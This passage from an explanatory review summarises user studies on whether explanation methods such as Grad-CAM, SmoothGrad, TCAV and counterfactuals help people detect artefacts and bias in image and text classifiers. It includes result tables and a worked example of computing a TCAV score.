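| SmoothGrad | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% |

Across all three sets, only Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation. The unrelated heatmap, which marked eye-catching parts of the picture, did not help, so the benefit did not come from people paying more attention. People without explanations did only modestly better than guessing, so the snow was less obvious than it seems in hindsight.

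The same six methods did not help another group of participants predict when a standard network would confuse two kinds of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model uses, but not what it responds to in that part. If the heatmap highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer does not know which ear shape matters. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights a face does not show whether the model responds to the person's sex, age or expression.

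### Artefacts that nobody mentions

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers, some sound and some reliant on a planted artefact. They told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible artefacts. About a quarter of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions.

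*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, the test for a suspected concept, which works in five steps:

1. Collect pictures of the concept, such as hospital tags, and a set of random pictures.
2. Record how one layer of the network responds to each picture, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The vector v, at right angles to the boundary, is the direction of the concept.
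3. For each picture x of a class, calculate S = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the layer's response and h turns that response into the class score. S is positive if a small step towards the concept would raise the score.
4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive.
5. Repeat this with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard the concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

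For example, if the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the picture counts towards the score. It would count just as much if S were 0.001.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
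|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who both knew about the artefact and saw TCAV scores rejected the model that relied on it. This makes sense because a TCAV score is labelled with the concept it tests, in this case the artefact, which leaves less for the viewer to interpret, although someone must first think of testing that concept.

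The comparison with the sound model is more favourable to heatmaps. People who saw SmoothGrad gave the reliant model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, whether or not they knew about the artefact. People who saw only predictions rated the reliant model the same as the sound one or higher. The heatmaps seem to have made participants doubtful without convincing them to reject the model. People who saw influential training pictures gave every model a median rating of 3, so the pictures did not help them tell the models apart. On a five-point scale, though, a one-point difference in medians can depend on a few people.

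### Why the two studies disagree

One reason is that some artefacts are easier to see in a heatmap than others. Snow covers much of a photograph and is easy to locate in a heatmap, while a small tag is easy to overlook and blur is hard to see in any heatmap.

The choice of examples also helped the students. Their ten photographs included a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, the two cases that best expose the classifier's reliance on snow. An auditor whose test pictures have the same skew as the training data might see no errors that reveal it.

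Software can choose more informative examples to show people, even when nobody suspects an artefact. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to choose between two classifiers that sorted posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One relied on features such as authors' names and message headers, and was right about 94.0% of posts from the original collection but only 57.3% of new web pages. The other, a cleaned-up version, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Most workers picked the better classifier after seeing explanations of a few posts. They did so considerably more often when the software chose posts whose explanations together covered as many important words as possible than when it chose posts at random. Choosing posts this way can reveal an artefact only if it appears in the posts available to the auditor.

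The students' training may also have mattered, because they knew what a misleading correlation was. Training can't be the whole explanation, since Colin and colleagues found a benefit among people recruited without regard to expertise.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Ribeiro and colleagues counted the participants who mentioned the snow, while Adebayo and colleagues' main result is how willing participants were to recommend the model. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in its pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A participant who gave a rating of 3 or 4 in Adebayo and colleagues' study may therefore still have noticed the artefact.

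People can miss a bias even when they know what to look for. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes an experiment with photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written on it. The researchers asked 50 online workers whether a network relied more on the picture or on the caption, and checked the answers against the network's accuracy on pictures without captions. Using heatmaps from integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, the workers were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They did not see TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that people would have done better with TCAV.

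### Comparing explanations with plain pictures

An explanation should also help people more than looking at the model's predictions does. To test this, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues invented two kinds of block animal that differed in leg position. They arranged the training data so that colour and block shape also correlated with the kind of animal, while background and posture did not. Participants said whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the model.

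One group saw 50 pictures sorted by the model's prediction and certainty. Another saw counterfactuals, in which each picture gradually changed until the model's answer changed. A third saw pictures with highlighted regions marking "concepts" that software had found inside the network. The table shows the share of correct answers from the 192 participants whose responses the researchers kept.

| Attribute | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Highlighted concepts |
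|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias but caused more false alarms about the background. Overall, they were not significantly better than sorted pictures. The background changed very slightly in the counterfactuals, and some participants concluded that it mattered. These participants were partly right, because changing the background reversed 2.6% of the model's predictions, compared with 3.9% for block shape, though the background's effect had no consistent direction.

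Participants did worse than guessing when they used the highlighted concepts. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and on its own, which is impossible for colour and shape because they occupy the same pixels. Attribution heatmaps have the same problem, although the study did not include any.

Participants also tended to miss the colour bias if they expected every picture to follow the pattern. One reasoned that colour could not matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. Real biases rarely hold in every case either, so an auditor who reasons this way could dismiss one after seeing a few exceptions.

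### Judging how biased a model is

An auditor often needs to know whether a bias is large enough to matter. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained five networks to tell doctors from nurses. They varied the share of men among the doctors in the training images and reversed it among the nurses. They then inspected 200 Grad-CAM heatmaps per network themselves and counted those that focused on the face, hair or head instead of features such as clothing or a stethoscope.

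| Men among training doctors | Accuracy gap between men and women (points) | Heatmaps focused on face or head | TCAV difference between men and women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 19% | 44.0 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 20% | 37.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 16% | 6.5 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 18% | 32.5 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 19% | 34.5 |

The heatmap counts are almost useless for estimating the bias. The accuracy gap rose roughly tenfold, but the difference between 16% and 19% could be due to chance with only 200 heatmaps. A heatmap centred on a face also does not prove that the network relies on sex, because the network could be responding to something else there.

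TCAV distinguished the balanced network from the others, but it gave a higher score to a network with a gap of 3.7 points than to one with a gap of 25.9 points. One reason may be that it counts how many pictures respond to a concept and ignores how strongly they respond. Its example pictures can also introduce another bias. Tong and Kagal's pictures of men and women showed mostly white people, so the scores for volleyball players partly measured race.

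A better measure compared the error rates for men and women among predictions whose heatmaps centred on the face. It ranked the five networks by bias almost correctly, reversing only the two most biased. But calculating it requires each person's sex and true occupation, and an auditor who has those can compute the accuracy gap directly. Tong and Kagal conclude that explanations estimated the degree of bias worse than an ordinary audit and did not take significantly less effort.

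Wang and colleagues tested people's judgements of individual predictions in a small study of hate-speech detection. Six annotators saw three explanations of a model's prediction for each of 48 comments that mention race, and rated from 1 to 5 how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The researchers compared these ratings with individual unfairness, measured as the change in the prediction when the comment mentions another group.

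| Explanation | Correlation between ratings and unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (absolute) | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention weights | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient × input (L2) | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Gradient × input (average) | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The annotators found the L2 version of gradient × input easiest to interpret, and four of the six said that unsigned scores helped them more than signed ones because they were less noisy. But the annotators' ratings with this version had little relation to the measured unfairness. It had done much better in the automatic test, which uses only the score of the identity word, while a person sees the scores of all the words.

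The ranking is uncertain. With 48 independent ratings, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.17 to 0.64 for a correlation of 0.43, and −0.17 to 0.39 for a correlation of 0.12. The study also had no group that rated the predictions without explanations. Some annotators may have guessed from the comment alone that a model would treat it unfairly.

### Warnings about bias

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to make parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Participants' decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided alone, but were only marginally fairer than with the recommendations and no chart.

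The recommendations were in fact balanced, and the researchers generated the bias figures at random. A warning may therefore make people more careful even when it is inaccurate. Since the chart showed the supposed bias directly, the experiment does not show whether people could find bias themselves.

### Methods without a human test

There is little evidence from user studies about LRP. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a study in which participants judged whether a black border around a picture had affected a network's prediction. They succeeded most often with concept relevance propagation, a version of LRP that produces separate heatmaps for different concepts inside the network. They rated ordinary LRP and integrated gradients as the clearest, so perceived clarity was again a poor guide to usefulness. The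 border was harder to see with SHAP, which removes patches of the picture, because the border ran through many patches and much of it remained when some were removed.

None of these studies tested DeepLIFT, extracted rules, or attribution scores for tabular data, although lenders and employers often work with tables. A rule such as "refuse everyone in group B" should be easier to understand than a heatmap, but a person could still overlook it among a thousand others. Even a simple, transparent model may not be enough for people to find bias. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people struggled to spot the mistakes of a linear model of house prices when they could see its coefficients.
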